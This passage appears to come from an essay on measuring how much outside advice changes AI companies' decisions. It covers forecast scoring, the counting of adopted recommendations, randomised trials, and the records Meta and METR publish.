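The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 10% forecast scores 0.81 for a hospital that has a break-in and 0.01 for one that does not. The table gives average scores for the earlier example, in which the chief executive moved from 10% to 22% after the adviser said 50%.

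| Estimate | Average score if 40% of the hospitals have a break-in | Average score if 10% do |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive before the advice, 10% | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Chief executive after the advice, 22% | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Adviser, 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The advice improved the chief executive's forecast in the first case and made it slightly worse in the second. The scorer would need forecasts on many different questions to judge whether the adviser is worth consulting. One release would not be enough, even with hundreds of hospitals, because a single criminal group might attack many of them in the same way.

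A decision can also prevent the event being forecast. If the chief executive delays the model and no hospital has a break-in, the adviser's warning may have been wrong, or the delay may have worked. Both people should therefore forecast what would happen under each option, and the scorer can mark only the forecasts for the option the company chose.

The method may make leaders more attached to the estimates they write down. A leader who knows about the scoring could also record a reckless plan beforehand to look open-minded afterwards. Comparing the plan with earlier memos and budgets would expose some of this. Company lawyers may object too, since a written 22% estimate could turn up in a lawsuit after an attack.

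For lower-stakes decisions, a company could run something closer to an experiment. It could list 40 planned product changes, record what it intends to do about each, and use a lottery to choose 20 to send to the advisers. If leaders then changed many more of those 20 plans than of the others, the advice would be the likely reason. Few people would want to use a lottery for high-stakes decisions, such as whether anyone warns hospitals about a dangerous model.

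### Counting the changes

Suppose a company's advisers make 20 recommendations in a year and the company adopts 12. The company could truthfully say that it followed 60% of the advice. But if records from before each meeting show that it already planned to do 7 of those 12, then at most 5 of the 20 recommendations, or 25%, could have changed its decisions.

Other pressures may have contributed even to those five. The company might have been sued between the two records, or investors might have objected to the same plan, as some did before OpenAI shelved erotic chats. Making the second record immediately after the meeting, before anyone else can intervene, would help separate the effect of the advice from these other causes, but it would miss advice that takes a month to have an effect.

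The count also treats all recommendations alike, so an adviser who wants a good adoption rate can suggest small changes that the company will obviously accept. To discourage this, the independent scorer could grade each recommendation by how much the company would have to give up to adopt it, before anybody knows whether it will. One major concession might then count for more than four new help pages.

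The Oversight Board believes that problems it has publicised sometimes get fixed later, even after Meta declined the recommendation, so the scorer could look at the eight rejected recommendations again after a year.

The largest omission from an adviser's record is the proposals that staff never make. If a product manager drops a risky feature because the hospital adviser would certainly object, there is no meeting or recommendation to count. A very effective adviser could therefore have an almost empty record, and so could one whom everybody ignores. An anonymous survey might distinguish between them by asking staff which ideas they had abandoned or changed because they expected an objection. The answers would be rough, since staff may credit the adviser with stopping ideas that would not have gone ahead anyway.

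### The records that companies publish

No frontier AI developer appears to publish its leaders' decisions and probability estimates from before and after they heard advice. Meta publishes its answers to the Oversight Board's recommendations, which are a useful part of such a record. It had answered 326 recommendations by the end of 2025 (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). One possible answer, "Work Meta Already Does", resembles the seven planned changes in the invented count.

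The Oversight Board's implementation rate depends heavily on what is counted. The Board counts about three quarters of its recommendations as implemented or in progress, but that includes work Meta says it already did. Of the 317 recommendations in the annual report, published information showed that Meta had fully implemented 60 and partially implemented 47, together about a third. Meta might have made some of these changes anyway, since the figures do not show what it had planned before the Board made its recommendations.

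METR has published both its original and its updated review of Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated research, with an appendix explaining the differences. Readers can see how the evaluators' opinion changed as Anthropic prepared to revise the report, but not whether any executive's opinion changed.
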